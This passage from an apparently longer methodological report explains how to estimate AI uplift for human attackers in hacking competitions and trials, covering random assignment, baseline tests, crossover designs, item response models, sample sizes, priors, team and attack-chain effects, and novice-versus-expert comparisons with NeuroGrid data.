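Statisticians have warned about this mistake in other fields. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, describe how social scientists distort their estimates when they control for a variable that the treatment may have changed, or use it to decide which participants to keep. NeuroGrid's ranking cohorts select participants in this way. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) calls controlling for a step on the path from cause to effect "overadjustment bias".

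The joint model with a separate term for AI avoids this mistake because it does not count AI's help as ability. But estimating that term requires some information from outside the condition players chose, which several study designs can provide.

### Random assignment

Separating uplift from ability requires knowing the skill gap between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. Assigning AI by lottery would make this gap zero, apart from chance differences. In the invented competition, AI users would then lead by about 1.0 logit, and all of that lead would be uplift.

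A lottery identifies the average uplift, but not any one person's uplift or how closely people's skill with AI follows their skill without it. Riedl and Weidmann could not separate the two skills in their second dataset, because none of its 1,621 people worked both alone and with AI.

*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* also assumes that the treatment does not change the errors in measurement, which random assignment does not guarantee. An AI agent that finds a published solution to an old hacking task would break this assumption, because it raises the person's score without making them better at attacking a new system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising at the level where people influence each other, which in a team contest means randomly assigning whole teams.

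Dropouts can bias the estimate even when a lottery decides who gets an AI agent. People who hoped for an agent and did not get one may lose interest and leave. If the least able tenth of the group without AI leaves and the analyst ignores them, the average ability of those who remain is about 0.2 logits higher, and the estimated uplift falls from 1.0 to 0.8 logits. Some people will also refuse to enter the lottery. A player who has spent months building an agent is unlikely to accept an even chance of competing without it, so the result may not apply to the most committed AI users.

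### Baseline tests and earlier records

Players can still choose whether to use AI in the competition if everyone first takes a baseline test, attempting some tasks without AI. The proof then no longer works, because subtracting c from the AI users' abilities would change their predicted results on the baseline test, where there is no uplift to offset the change.

In the invented competition, AI users would lead by 0.8 logits on the baseline test and by 1.8 in the contest, so the estimated uplift is 1.0. This calculation assumes that, without AI, both groups' results would have changed by the same amount between the test and the contest. That assumption is doubtful if those who bring AI also care more about winning. If working longer hours would have improved their contest results by 0.3 logits even without AI, the estimate would be 1.3 instead of 1.0. The baseline tasks also have to require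 the same skills as the contest, and players have to take them seriously even if there is no prize.

A short test is a noisy measure of ability, as a survey is, so simply adjusting for its scores leaves the uplift estimate biased. In the invented competition, the estimate would be about 1.4 with five baseline tasks and 1.2 with 20. An item response model can avoid this bias by analysing the test and the contest together, but only if it allows AI users and non-users to have different average abilities. If it assumes one population, it pulls both groups' estimated abilities towards the same average, which causes the same bias.

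Organisers should hold the baseline test before anyone starts using AI for the contest. Blackwell et al. explain that measuring after a treatment risks recording the treatment's effects, while measuring before it may influence how participants respond later. Some studies have found that such influence lasted for weeks. A baseline test might give players practice or reveal what kind of tasks to expect. That is not too serious if it affects both groups equally, but it could change the uplift if practice makes AI less useful.

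A test after the contest cannot replace one before it, because people's answers may include what the AI taught them. Peh and colleagues switch off the AI once candidates have submitted their work and ask them questions about it, which is a good way to find out whether they understand what they submitted. But an analyst who used those answers to measure prior ability would again subtract part of the AI's effect.

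Results from earlier competitions can serve as a baseline test without taking up the players' time. Ideally, they come from before each player started using AI. They have to be on the same difficulty scale as the present contest, which requires anchor tasks or some other link between the competitions.

A player almost certainly had no help from an AI agent in a 2021 contest, but may have learned a great deal since then. A result from last year is a better guide to present skill, but the player may already have used AI to get it. If AI users have improved faster than non-users since the earlier contest for reasons other than AI, the estimate of uplift will be too high. With results from two contests before AI, the analyst can check whether the people who later adopted it were already improving faster. Beginners have no earlier results, so this method provides little evidence about the people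 for whom AI might matter most.

### Working both with and without AI

In a crossover design, each person does some tasks with AI and others without it. Comparing each person's two sets of results cancels out differences in ability between people. This works even for a group of enthusiasts who all chose to use AI, but the uplift estimate then applies only to people like them.

The order of the sessions with and without AI has to vary between participants. Suppose the true uplift is 1.0 logits, and people do 0.3 logits better in the second session because they have warmed up. If everyone works alone first, the estimated uplift is 1.3. If a random half starts with AI, that half shows a difference of 0.7 and the other half 1.3, which average to the correct 1.0. Each set of tasks also has to appear equally often with and without AI, because an easy set used more often with AI could inflate the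 estimate.

Riedl and Weidmann's data come close to this design, since different people answered the same questions alone and with AI. Participants always worked alone first. To check whether this order mattered, Riedl and Weidmann looked at participants who were randomly assigned to do a second round alone before they received AI. These participants did slightly worse in the second round, which suggests tiredness more than practice. The published gains from AI are therefore more likely to be slightly too small than too large.

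Varying the order does not correct for carry-over. People who start with AI may learn something from it that helps them when they later work alone. If that raises their later performance by 0.4 logits, the half who start with AI show a difference of only 0.6, and the average falls from 1 to 0.8. The analyst can use just the first session, which is an ordinary randomised trial, but this loses half of the data and the comparison of each person with themselves. Carry-over could also increase the measured difference, if people make less effort without AI once they are used to having it.

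Some competitions might already allow comparisons of the same person with and without AI, because players with an agent do not necessarily use it on every task. In logs of AI use, the same player would then have A = 1 on some tasks and A = 0 on others. But players choose when to use the agent, and someone who turns to it only when stuck will use it on the tasks they personally find hardest, which will make AI look less helpful than it is. Randomly choosing which tasks allow AI for each player would remove this problem.

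### Randomly offered access

Organisers who do not want to forbid AI can randomly choose which players to offer free access to an agent. Players then decide whether to use it. The analyst compares everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not, regardless of whether they used AI. Dividing the difference in results by the difference in AI use gives the estimate of uplift.

For example, suppose 60% of the players who are offered AI use it, and 10% of those who aren't offered it use their own. If the players with an offer solve 12 percentage points more of the tasks, the uplift is 12/(0.6 − 0.1), or 24 percentage points. This calculation works better in percentage points than in log-odds, because the log-odds of a mixed group are not the average of its members' log-odds.

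The calculation is valid only if the offer affects results solely through AI use. Free access that comes with a training session would break this condition. The calculation also assumes that the offer does not deter anyone who would otherwise have used AI. Even then, it estimates uplift only among people whose decision to use AI depends on the offer. It excludes enthusiasts who would bring an agent anyway and players who would never use one.

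The main weakness is imprecision. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the margin of error, and if the offer increased AI use by only 10 percentage points, dividing by 0.1 would multiply the margin by ten. The increase could easily be that small now that so many people already have AI subscriptions.

### Secret use of AI

All of these designs need some results that people achieved without AI. If 20% of the comparison group in a randomised trial secretly uses AI and benefits as much as everyone else, an uplift of 1.0 logit will look like about 0.8. In a crossover study, secret use in the unaided session shrinks the estimate in the same way.

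Secret AI use distorts a baseline test even more when players choose whether to use AI, because those who like AI are probably the ones who will be tempted to cheat. If a quarter of the AI users in the invented competition cheat on the baseline test and no non-users do, the apparent skill gap rises from 0.8 to 1.05 logits and the estimated uplift falls to 0.75. If all the AI users cheat, they lead by 1.8 logits in both the baseline test and the competition, so AI seems to have no effect. The model then counts the uplift as ability, just as it does in a competition without a baseline test.

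Results alone can provide some evidence of cheating, because people and agents find different tasks hard. In the university CTF that IBM and William & Mary studied, agents were about twice as likely as human teams to solve one logic task. Given five unrelated tasks like that one, an agent would be about 40 times as likely as a human team to solve them all. But a very able person would solve them all too, so this pattern should prompt organisers to ask questions, not to disqualify anyone.

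Removing people who admit to cheating can bias the estimate even when they tell the truth. If less able participants were more likely to turn to AI, removing them leaves an unusually strong comparison group, the same problem that dropout causes. In a randomised trial, the analyst can instead keep them in their original group and divide the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups, as with a random offer. If everyone in the AI group used AI and 20% of the comparison group did, the difference in use is 0.8, and dividing a measured uplift of 0.8 by it gives roughly the correct value of 1.0. But the share of cheats is seldom known exactly. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the corrected uplift could be from about 0.9 to 1.1.

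### When none of these designs is possible

Many competitions have already ended without anyone testing the players beforehand or randomly assigning AI use. The analyst can still report the 1.8 logits as a difference in performance between people who used AI and those who did not. To say anything about uplift, the analyst has to state how large the skill gap between the two groups might be and subtract it, which is a simple sensitivity analysis.

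If AI had no effect in the invented competition, the average AI user would have to be more able than 96% of non-users. Readers who find that implausible can conclude that AI helped at least a little. If they also believe that AI users were no less able than non-users, they can put the uplift between 0 and 1.8 logits. That second belief may be wrong where beginners bring AI because they expect to struggle, in which case the uplift could be more than 1.8 logits.

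The analyst can narrow this range with outside evidence, such as earlier results for some of the players. Suppose this evidence suggests a skill gap of 0.5 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the remaining doubt. The estimated uplift is then 1.3 logits, with a 95% range from about 0.3 to 2.3. Increasing the number of players from 200 to 20,000 would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about the skill gap. A baseline test of even a small random sample of players would narrow it more, provided those chosen agreed to take it and worked without AI.

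## How well does the model work with few participants and incomplete results?

In a randomised trial with 160 people and 20 tasks of suitable difficulty, an item response model can estimate average uplift to within about 0.35 logits. Its estimates of each person's skill, and of how sharply each task separates strong participants from weak ones, are much less precise. Competition results are harder to use, because players skip tasks, work in teams and get stuck partway through an attack.

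### How many people the model needs

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested these models on simulated AI benchmarks. They took task characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated results under three common item response models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The established methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of task characteristics when there were few AI models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

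A benchmark may have thousands of questions and few AI models, while a hacking trial might have a hundred people and 20 tasks, which the established methods can easily handle. But the warning about abilities still applies, since a contest that attracts both beginners and professionals may have two clusters of ability instead of one.

A simulation of classroom tests is closer in size. In *Estimability before accuracy*, Özdemir (2026) generated results for 40 to 200 people on 20 questions and fitted the two-parameter model to them. The table shows how often the software reached a solution with finite estimates. In the last two columns, 15% of the answers are missing, and the last column is for a larger model that also estimates how likely people are to attempt each question.

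| People | All answers present | 15% missing | 15% missing, with attempts modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42–46% | 19–23% | 0–5% |
| 60 | 66–83% | 50–61% | 8–22% |
| 80 | 92–96% | 77–87% | 33–60% |
| 100 | 95–99% | 92–96% | 71–83% |
| 120 | 99–100% | 98% | 83–92% |
| 200 | 99–100% | 98–100% | 97–99% |

Even when the fitting procedure reached a solution, its discrimination estimates could be much too high. With 40 people and complete answers, the largest estimate averaged 5.8, although no true value was above 2. With 200 people, the average was still 2.6. The typical error in a person's estimated ability fell only from 0.45 standard deviations with 40 people to 0.40 with 200, because it depends mostly on how many questions that person answers.

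The Rasch model needs fewer people than the two-parameter model because it has no discriminations to estimate. Blanchin, Hardouin and colleagues (2013), in *Power and Sample Size Determination for the Group Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, mention rules of thumb of 50 people for the Rasch model and 200 for the two-parameter model, but add that such rules usually lack theoretical justification. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives 500 as a common minimum for almost any item response model. It notes that the Rasch model is usually treated as an exception, but that researchers have questioned this because its results can be unstable in small samples.

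*The Shoulder Function Index (SFInX)* cites a guideline by Linacre that is easier to check. It recommends 100 people to estimate a question's difficulty to within 0.5 logits with 95% confidence, or 64 if the questions suit the people well and 144 if they do not. The numbers follow because each person contributes p(1 − p) of information about a task's difficulty, where p is their chance of solving it. That is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 5%. By the same arithmetic, a task that 5% of people solve would need more than 300 people.

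More attempts by the same participants are no substitute for more participants. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that running one AI model repeatedly may reduce the noise in its results but does not add an independent respondent. The 11,000 attempts in CWE-bench therefore represent only eleven respondents. Researchers also cannot safely make up for a shortage of people by adding AI agents, since agents may find different tasks hard than people do.

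These minimums are mostly for estimating the difficulty or discrimination of individual tasks. In a randomised trial where everyone gets the same tasks, an error in one task's estimated difficulty affects both groups in much the same way, so it has little effect on the estimate of uplift. The sample size for estimating uplift needs a separate calculation.

### How large an uplift a trial can detect

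Suppose a trial has n people in each arm, one with AI and one without. Their abilities have a standard deviation of σ logits. The approximate standard error of the estimated uplift is

√(2(σ² + 1/I)/n),

where I is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks. The term σ² comes from real differences between people, and 1/I is the noise from judging each person on a limited number of tasks. Averaging over n people divides both by n, and comparing two groups doubles the result.

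A trial has 80% power to detect an uplift if four out of five such trials would give a statistically significant result. With the usual 5% threshold, this requires an uplift of about 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes σ = 1. A well-matched task contributes about 0.2 to I, slightly below the maximum of 0.25, because people's abilities differ.

| People in each arm | Tasks | Standard error | Detectable uplift |
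|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 well-matched | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 55 | 20 well-matched | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 20 well-matched | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 20 well-matched | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 5 well-matched | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 20 that 5% of people solve | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 3 that 5% of people solve | 0.45 | 1.25 |

The RAND trial had about 80 people in each arm, and the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had about 55. With 20 suitable tasks, either would be large enough to detect a moderate uplift of 0.5 logits, which raises a 50% chance of success to 62%. But tasks like RAND's harder chains, which almost nobody finished, would require a much larger sample. A trial with only three tasks that 5% of people solve would need about 500 people in each arm to detect the same uplift.

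Blanchin and colleagues' 2013 simulations support the formula. With 50 people in each group, ten questions and σ = 1, the squared standard error was 0.062, and the formula gives about 0.06. *A simple ratio-based approach for power and sample size determination* (Sébille, Blanchin and colleagues, 2014) derives a rule from nearly a million combinations of design choices. For 20 tasks and σ = 1, this rule requires 34% more people than a study that could measure ability directly, while the formula above requires 25% more. With 80 people in each group, both give a standard error of about 0.18.

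The riskiest assumption is that σ is 1. If it were 2, as it might be in a trial open to both novices and professionals, the detectable uplift would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9 logits. *Power and sample size determination for the group comparison of patient-reported outcomes* (Blanchin, Guilleux and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with 15 questions and 300 people in each group, in which power drops from 89.5% to 75.7% if the variance of ability is 0.5 instead of the planned 0.25. Wrong guesses about the questions' difficulties mattered little, as long as the questions suited the people overall.

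They also report that this kind of power calculation still worked in simulations where ability did not follow a bell curve. This is compatible with the problems Jiang and colleagues found, because comparing two groups' averages is easier than ranking individuals.

Measuring skill beforehand can partly make up for a small sample. If a baseline test correlates 0.6 with ability, adjusting for it reduces the σ² in the formula from 1 to 0.64. A trial with 80 people per arm is then as precise as one with about 112 per arm.

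### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula uses one value of I for both arms, but AI changes the chance of success. An uplift of 1.25 logits would raise a 5% success rate to about 14%, so the AI users' results would be more informative than the formula assumes. If we allow for this difference and compare the average number of tasks solved, the detectable uplift for the three hard tasks falls from 1.25 to about 1.1 logits.

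Very low success rates cause a different problem. If 80 people without AI each attempt three tasks and succeed 5% of the time, they will have about 12 successes in total. At 1%, they would have two or three, and in roughly one trial in ten they would have none. If anyone with AI then succeeded, the estimated uplift would be infinite, and an ordinary margin of error would be of little use.

Blanchin and colleagues' 2013 paper reports that a similar approximation understated power when the questions were too hard. In the worst case, it predicted 60% power, while the simulations gave 83%. However, in the conditions with the largest discrepancies, the simulated variance is almost the same whether or not the questions are too hard. It should be higher when they are too hard, as it is in the simulations with no true difference between the groups. This looks like an error in the simulations, so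 the discrepancy isn't good evidence that hard tasks reduce power less than the formula implies.

The formula also assumes that AI helps equally on every task. If uplift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the detectable uplift rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 with 20 well-matched tasks, and from 1.25 to about 1.5 with the three hard tasks.

When these complications matter, *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory*, a tutorial for psychologists, recommends simulating the trial instead. Researchers choose plausible abilities, difficulties and uplift, generate a thousand artificial trials, and analyse each one exactly as they plan to analyse the real data. The power is the share of these trials that give a significant result. Simulation also shows how often the software fails to reach a solution, which no formula does.

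### People who solve everything or nothing

Without a prior, people who solve every task or none have no finite ability estimate, and they can be a majority. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition, 517 of the 958 human-only teams solved none of the tasks. If 80 people tried three tasks, each with a 5% solve rate, about 69 of them would solve nothing.

A task's discrimination can be infinite too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, explains that this happens when a task separates strong and weak models perfectly, which is more likely to occur by chance in a small sample.

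A prior keeps the estimates finite, but it can also largely determine them. The table shows the most probable ability, under bell-curve priors with mean 0, of three people who each attempted 20 tasks of difficulty 0.

| Tasks solved | No prior | Prior SD 0.5 | Prior SD 1 | Prior SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 20 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

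For the person who solved 15 tasks, priors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give nearly the same ability estimate. For the person who solved all 20, the estimate comes mostly from the prior, because a perfect score shows that their ability is high but not how high.

If most participants with AI solve every task, the estimated uplift depends heavily on assumptions about abilities beyond the hardest task. This ceiling limits how well a trial can measure a large uplift, and it will probably become more common as AI agents improve.

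*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. This avoids a ceiling in the comparison group, but if people with AI fail too, we learn very little from the trial. Including a wide range of difficulties is safer and need not reduce precision much. For example, if AI adds 4 logits and each arm has 80 people, ten tasks suited to people without AI and ten suited to people with it would give a standard error of about 0.19, compared with 0.18 for 20 well-matched tasks when the uplift is small.

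Analysts can leave out tasks that nobody in either arm solved, since these add almost nothing to the estimate, but they should report how many there were. They should keep tasks that only AI users solved. The estimated difficulty of these tasks for people without AI is infinite, which is inconvenient, but they may be the strongest evidence of uplift in the trial.

### Checking how much the prior matters

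A prior on uplift itself pulls the estimate towards its own mean. If that mean is 0 and the prior's standard deviation is s, the new estimate is approximately

original estimate × s²/(s² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error. Suppose the original estimate is 1.0 logit. With 20 well-matched tasks and 80 people in each arm, the estimate becomes 0.97 if s = 1 and 0.89 if s = 0.5. With the three hard tasks, it becomes 0.83 or 0.55. In the second trial, a reader who disagrees with the prior has good reason to disagree with the result.

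Analysts can check for this by repeating the analysis with each prior half as wide and twice as wide. The choice of prior matters little if the uplift estimate hardly changes, but if it changes a lot, they should report the whole range. They can also compare the uncertainty about uplift before and after adding the data. If it has barely shrunk, the results contained little information about uplift.

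A very wide prior isn't necessarily cautious. A standard deviation of 10 logits for both abilities and difficulties implies that more than four-fifths of player-task pairings have a chance of success below 5% or above 95%. Simulating results from the priors before looking at the real ones would reveal this.

Reasonable priors help in small samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Using priors raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% on one benchmark and from 38% to 76% on another.

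But priors can also hide useless task estimates. Özdemir warns that people's ability scores will look plausible even then, because the prior pulls the scores towards the average. In simulations of the larger model with 40 people, one estimation method reported success 73–82% of the time, yet the highest discriminations averaged 19 or more. Researchers should therefore report the number of failed fits and the largest discrimination alongside the scores.

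Using one prior for everyone's ability and then comparing the two arms' averages would also shrink the estimated uplift from 1.0 to about 0.8 with 20 tasks. Estimating uplift directly in the model avoids this.

### Tasks that players did not try

In most competitions, players choose which tasks to attempt, so simple averages favour people who stick to easy tasks. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this for several fields, including security products tested against different attacks. A third of the product-attack combinations were missing, and one weak product had faced only easy attacks. The ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while the two-parameter model recovered the true order. When 70% of the combinations were missing and difficulties spanned 5 logits, the correlation for averages fell to 0.24, whereas the model's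 correlation never fell below 0.99.

Players in a real contest would be much harder to rank than the products in Kang's simulation. Kang generated the data from the same kind of model used to analyse them, and each product faced each of its attacks 500 times, whereas a player solves a task once or not at all. The simulation shows that the model can correct for differences in task difficulty when the gaps in the data depend only on difficulty. This correction requires some overlap between the attacks that different products face, and Kang made sure that each product faced at least two attacks and each attack at least three products.

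The model is less reliable when players skip the tasks they expect to fail. If only specialists attempt a cryptography task, it will look easier than it would be for everyone else. Özdemir's results are mildly reassuring about ability estimates, because the typical error grew by only 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations even when people were three times as likely to skip a question they would have got wrong. But only 15% of answers were missing in that comparison, and many competition players skip most of the tasks.

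AI may also change which tasks people attempt. Suppose that of 100 people offered a task without AI, 40 try it and 20 succeed, while of 100 people offered it with AI, 80 try it and 32 succeed. The share of everyone who succeeds rises from 20% to 32%, an uplift of about 0.6 logits. In a randomised trial, this is the fair comparison, because AI influenced who tried. Counting only those who tried would make AI seem harmful, since their success rate falls from 50% to 40%. The comparison across everyone measures AI's effect on whether people solve the task in the time available, including any effect on their willingness to start.

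To estimate ability, however, analysts need to know whether a player failed an unsolved task or never tried it. Most scoreboards record only correct flags, but organisers can also log when players open a task or submit a wrong answer, which requires no extra players. Someone who read the task and gave up after a minute is still hard to classify.

In Özdemir's simulations, a model that also estimates the chance of attempting each task did not work reliably until there were well over 100 people, and even then it was rarely more accurate than treating missing answers as missing. Keeping only people who attempted every task is worse, because if each person has an independent 15% chance of skipping each of 20 tasks, only about 4% of people remain.

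A better solution is to assign the tasks in advance, so that participants don't choose which ones they attempt. Organisers could give each person a random half of the 20 tasks and enough time to try all ten. For the same precision, the trial would need about 96 people in each arm instead of 80, a modest increase, because each person's result is noisier when it is based on half as many tasks.

### Teams that pool their skills

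A team can solve a task if any one of its members can. If four people of ability 0 work independently on a task of difficulty 1, each has a 27% chance of solving it, so the team has a 71% chance, the same as one person of ability 1.9. On a task of difficulty 3, the team performs like a person of ability 1.5, and on one of difficulty −1, like a person of ability 4.2. No single ability describes the team across all three tasks, so the Rasch model fits badly. The two-parameter model can account for some of this variation by giving tasks a higher discrimination for teams. Real teams also share ideas and divide the work, which makes it even harder to attribute their results to individuals.

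The simplest remedy is to treat each team as one participant and estimate uplift for teams. This shrinks the sample, because 160 people in teams of four make only 20 teams in each arm. If teams differed in ability as much as individuals do, the smallest detectable uplift with 20 well-matched tasks would double from 0.5 to 1.0 logit. If organisers formed the teams at random, strong and weak members would partly balance out, and that figure might be closer to 0.6. But random teams would be less like the established groups that enter competitions.

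Researchers can't convert team results into individual results without knowing who did what. Competition platforms usually record which account submitted the flag, but the account's owner may not have solved the task. Researchers who want to know about lone attackers should have participants work alone, even though this takes more supervision.

### Attack chains whose steps depend on each other

Attack chains violate the model's assumption that a person's results on different tasks are independent once their ability is known. Someone who cannot get past the first step may never see the second. If an analyst counts the later steps as failures, one obstacle counts several times. People who happened to get past it then look far more able than people who did not, and the ability estimates look more precise than they are.

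Tasks can also be linked when nobody designed them as a chain. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 AI models on a public leaderboard and found evidence of dependence between questions. In a CTF, two tasks may depend on the same obscure piece of software.

Linked steps provide less information than separate tasks. If 20 steps formed four chains of five, and people solved either all of a chain or none of it, the 20 steps would give only as much information as four separate tasks. With 80 people in each arm, the smallest detectable uplift would then be about 0.7 logits instead of 0.5.

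An analyst can treat the steps that people never reached as missing. This is reasonable because the analyst knows why they are missing, but it leaves few results for the later steps. If 80 people begin a five-step chain and half of those who attempt each step pass it, only 40, 20, 10 and 5 reach the next four steps. That gives 155 attempts in total, compared with 400 if everyone had attempted every step.

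Romero-Severson and colleagues had this problem in their pilot study, in which ten people with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology procedure. Five could use an AI model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, only one person without AI and three with it reached the third day, and all four succeeded. The researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from the last stage about who needed help with it.

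They recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In a hacking trial, organisers could start everyone on each step as if the earlier steps had succeeded. This provides 80 results for every step, but takes more of each participant's time and no longer measures whether anybody could complete the whole attack. Organisers could assign half of the participants to the full chain, but halving the sample makes the smallest detectable uplift about 1.4 times as large in each half.

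Scoring each chain as a single result, such as the number of steps completed, avoids counting one failure several times. It requires no extra participants, but it hides which steps AI helped with.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power. That makes sense for a study of their size, because with five people in each group, the number of successes would have to differ by at least four to be statistically significant. But the argument is weaker for trials with 160 people, which can measure a moderate uplift if most participants can attempt most of the tasks.

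### Several kinds of skill

A single ability score can be misleading when people are good at different things. The safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed are an extreme case. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in the AI models' abilities, while three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious, so averaging the two would hide that difference.

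Skills in hacking probably conflict less. Uneven skills are a limited problem in a randomised trial where everyone attempts the same tasks, because both arms should contain a similar mix of specialists. They matter more in a competition where people choose their tasks. A cryptography specialist who attempts only cryptography tasks will get a high estimate of general ability, and the model will overestimate how well that person would do on other kinds of task.

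Analysts can estimate a separate ability for each field and let the abilities be correlated, so that success in one field is weaker evidence of skill in another. But each ability is then estimated from fewer tasks. If 20 well-matched tasks are split equally among four fields, real differences between people account for about 80% of the variation in estimated overall ability, but about 50% for one field considered by itself. With 80 people in each arm, the smallest uplift the study can detect in one field is about 0.6 logits.

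Showing that AI helps more in one field than in another is harder still. If people's abilities in the two fields correlate at 0.5, the two uplifts would have to differ by about 0.8 logits. With 20 tasks in each field instead of five, a difference of about 0.5 logits would be enough, but participants would have 80 tasks to attempt. If participants have only one working day, researchers will usually have to choose between covering several fields and measuring one of them well.

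## Can the model show whether AI helps novices more than experts?

An item response model can show who benefits most from AI if it has results for each task instead of total scores, and some measure of what the AI users can do without AI. The answer also depends on the scale, because the same results can show novices gaining more as a ratio and experts gaining more in percentage points.

### Letting uplift vary with ability

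So far, the model has given everyone the same uplift on a given task. One more term lets uplift change with ability:

log-odds of solving = θ + (δ + λθ)A − b

As before, A is 1 with AI and 0 without it. The uplift for a person of ability 0 is δ, and uplift changes by λ (lambda) with each extra logit of ability. AI helps experts more if λ is positive, which widens the gap between strong and weak players, and helps novices more if λ is negative, which narrows it. The table shows a novice of ability −1 and an expert of ability 1, with δ = 1.

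| λ | Novice's uplift | Expert's uplift | Expert's lead without AI | Expert's lead with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At λ = −1, everyone with AI performs equally well, and a person's own skill no longer matters.

When players choose whether to use AI, the analyst cannot determine λ from the results, for the same reason they cannot determine δ. An AI user's log-odds are δ + (1 + λ)θ − b, and the analyst never observes θ separately. A narrow spread of results among AI users could mean that AI narrows the gaps between people, or that people of similar ability chose to use it.

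If each person works only with AI or only without it, the results may not show whether AI helps novices more than experts, even though random assignment gives both groups the same spread of ability. Suppose performance has a standard deviation of 1 logit in both groups. AI may have helped everyone equally. Or it may have helped novices more, with a λ of −0.4 that would shrink the standard deviation to 0.6, while differences in people's skill at using AI, with a standard deviation of 0.8, brought it back to 1. Both explanations predict the same results if ability and skill at using AI are normally distributed.

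A baseline test before random assignment separates these explanations, because it shows whether the people who were weaker without AI gained more from it. But the estimate of λ is much less precise than the estimate of average uplift. In a trial with 80 people in each arm, 20 well-matched tasks, and a standard deviation in ability of 1 logit, a 20-task baseline test gives 80% power to detect a λ of about 0.33 in either direction. With only a skills survey that correlates 0.5 with ability, λ would have to be about 0.9 for the same power. Both figures assume that people of equal ability use AI equally well, and the trial would need to be larger if they do not.

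Subtracting each person's baseline result from their later result with AI can make AI seem to help novices more even when it helps everyone equally. Some people do well on a short test partly through luck, which won't carry over to later tasks. With five well-matched baseline tasks, about half of the variation in estimated ability is luck. If the true uplift is 1 logit for everyone, people who seem to be 1 logit above average will appear to gain only 0.5, and those who seem to be 1 logit below will appear to gain 1.5. This regression to the mean looks the same as a real novice advantage with λ = −0.5. Comparing people with and without AI who had the same baseline score avoids the error, because luck affects both groups equally.

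### Who gains more depends on the scale

Suppose λ is zero, so AI adds 1 logit for both the novice and the expert. The table shows their chances of solving an easy, a medium and a hard task.

| Task difficulty | Novice without and with AI | Novice's gain in points | Expert without and with AI | Expert's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73%, 88% | 15 | 95%, 98% | 3 |
| 0 | 27%, 50% | 23 | 73%, 88% | 15 |
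| 2 | 5%, 12% | 7 | 27%, 50% | 23 |

In percentage points, the novice gains more on the first two tasks and the expert gains more on the hard one. The two gains are equal on a task of difficulty 0.5. With the same AI and the same people, a trial with mostly easy tasks would therefore show AI helping novices more, and a trial with mostly hard tasks would show the opposite.

Ratios have a different bias. The novice's chance of success rises by a larger factor on every task because it starts lower. If we compare failure rates instead, the expert seems to benefit more. On the medium task, AI cuts the novice's failure rate by 32% and the expert's by 56%.

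Log-odds are not neutral either. On the medium task, a gain of 1 logit takes the novice's odds from 0.4 to 1 and the expert's from 2.7 to 7.4, so the expert gains more if we measure skill in odds. Changing the scale can change which group gains more, but not whether a group gets better or worse. If AI makes novices better and experts worse, that is true on any of these scales.

The right scale depends on the decision. A government that wants to know how many more attacks will succeed needs the percentage-point gain for each skill level on tasks as hard as real attacks, multiplied by the number of people at that level. The RAND trial's gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants are useful for this only if real attacks resemble its easiest chain. Researchers can let readers choose a scale by publishing success rates with and without AI for each skill group on each task.

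### NeuroGrid in log-odds

Real results from Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition show how much the choice matters. On the easiest tasks, the AI teams' solve rate was 42.6%, or log-odds of ln(0.426/0.574) = −0.298, and the human-only teams' rate was 19.1%, or −1.444. The gap is about 1.15 logits on these tasks and 1.39 at the next level.

| Tasks | AI teams | Human-only teams | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in logits |
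|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 23.5 | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 14.2 | 3.4 | 1.39 |

From very easy to easy tasks, the AI teams' lead shrinks by two-fifths in percentage points but grows by half as a ratio and by a fifth in log-odds. Hack The Box emphasizes the ratios. It gives 2.40 for very easy tasks, slightly more than the 2.2 in the table because it averages the ratios for individual tasks. It reports that the ratio peaks at 3.89 on medium tasks and falls to 2.97 on hard ones, which it calls the "Difficulty Paradox".

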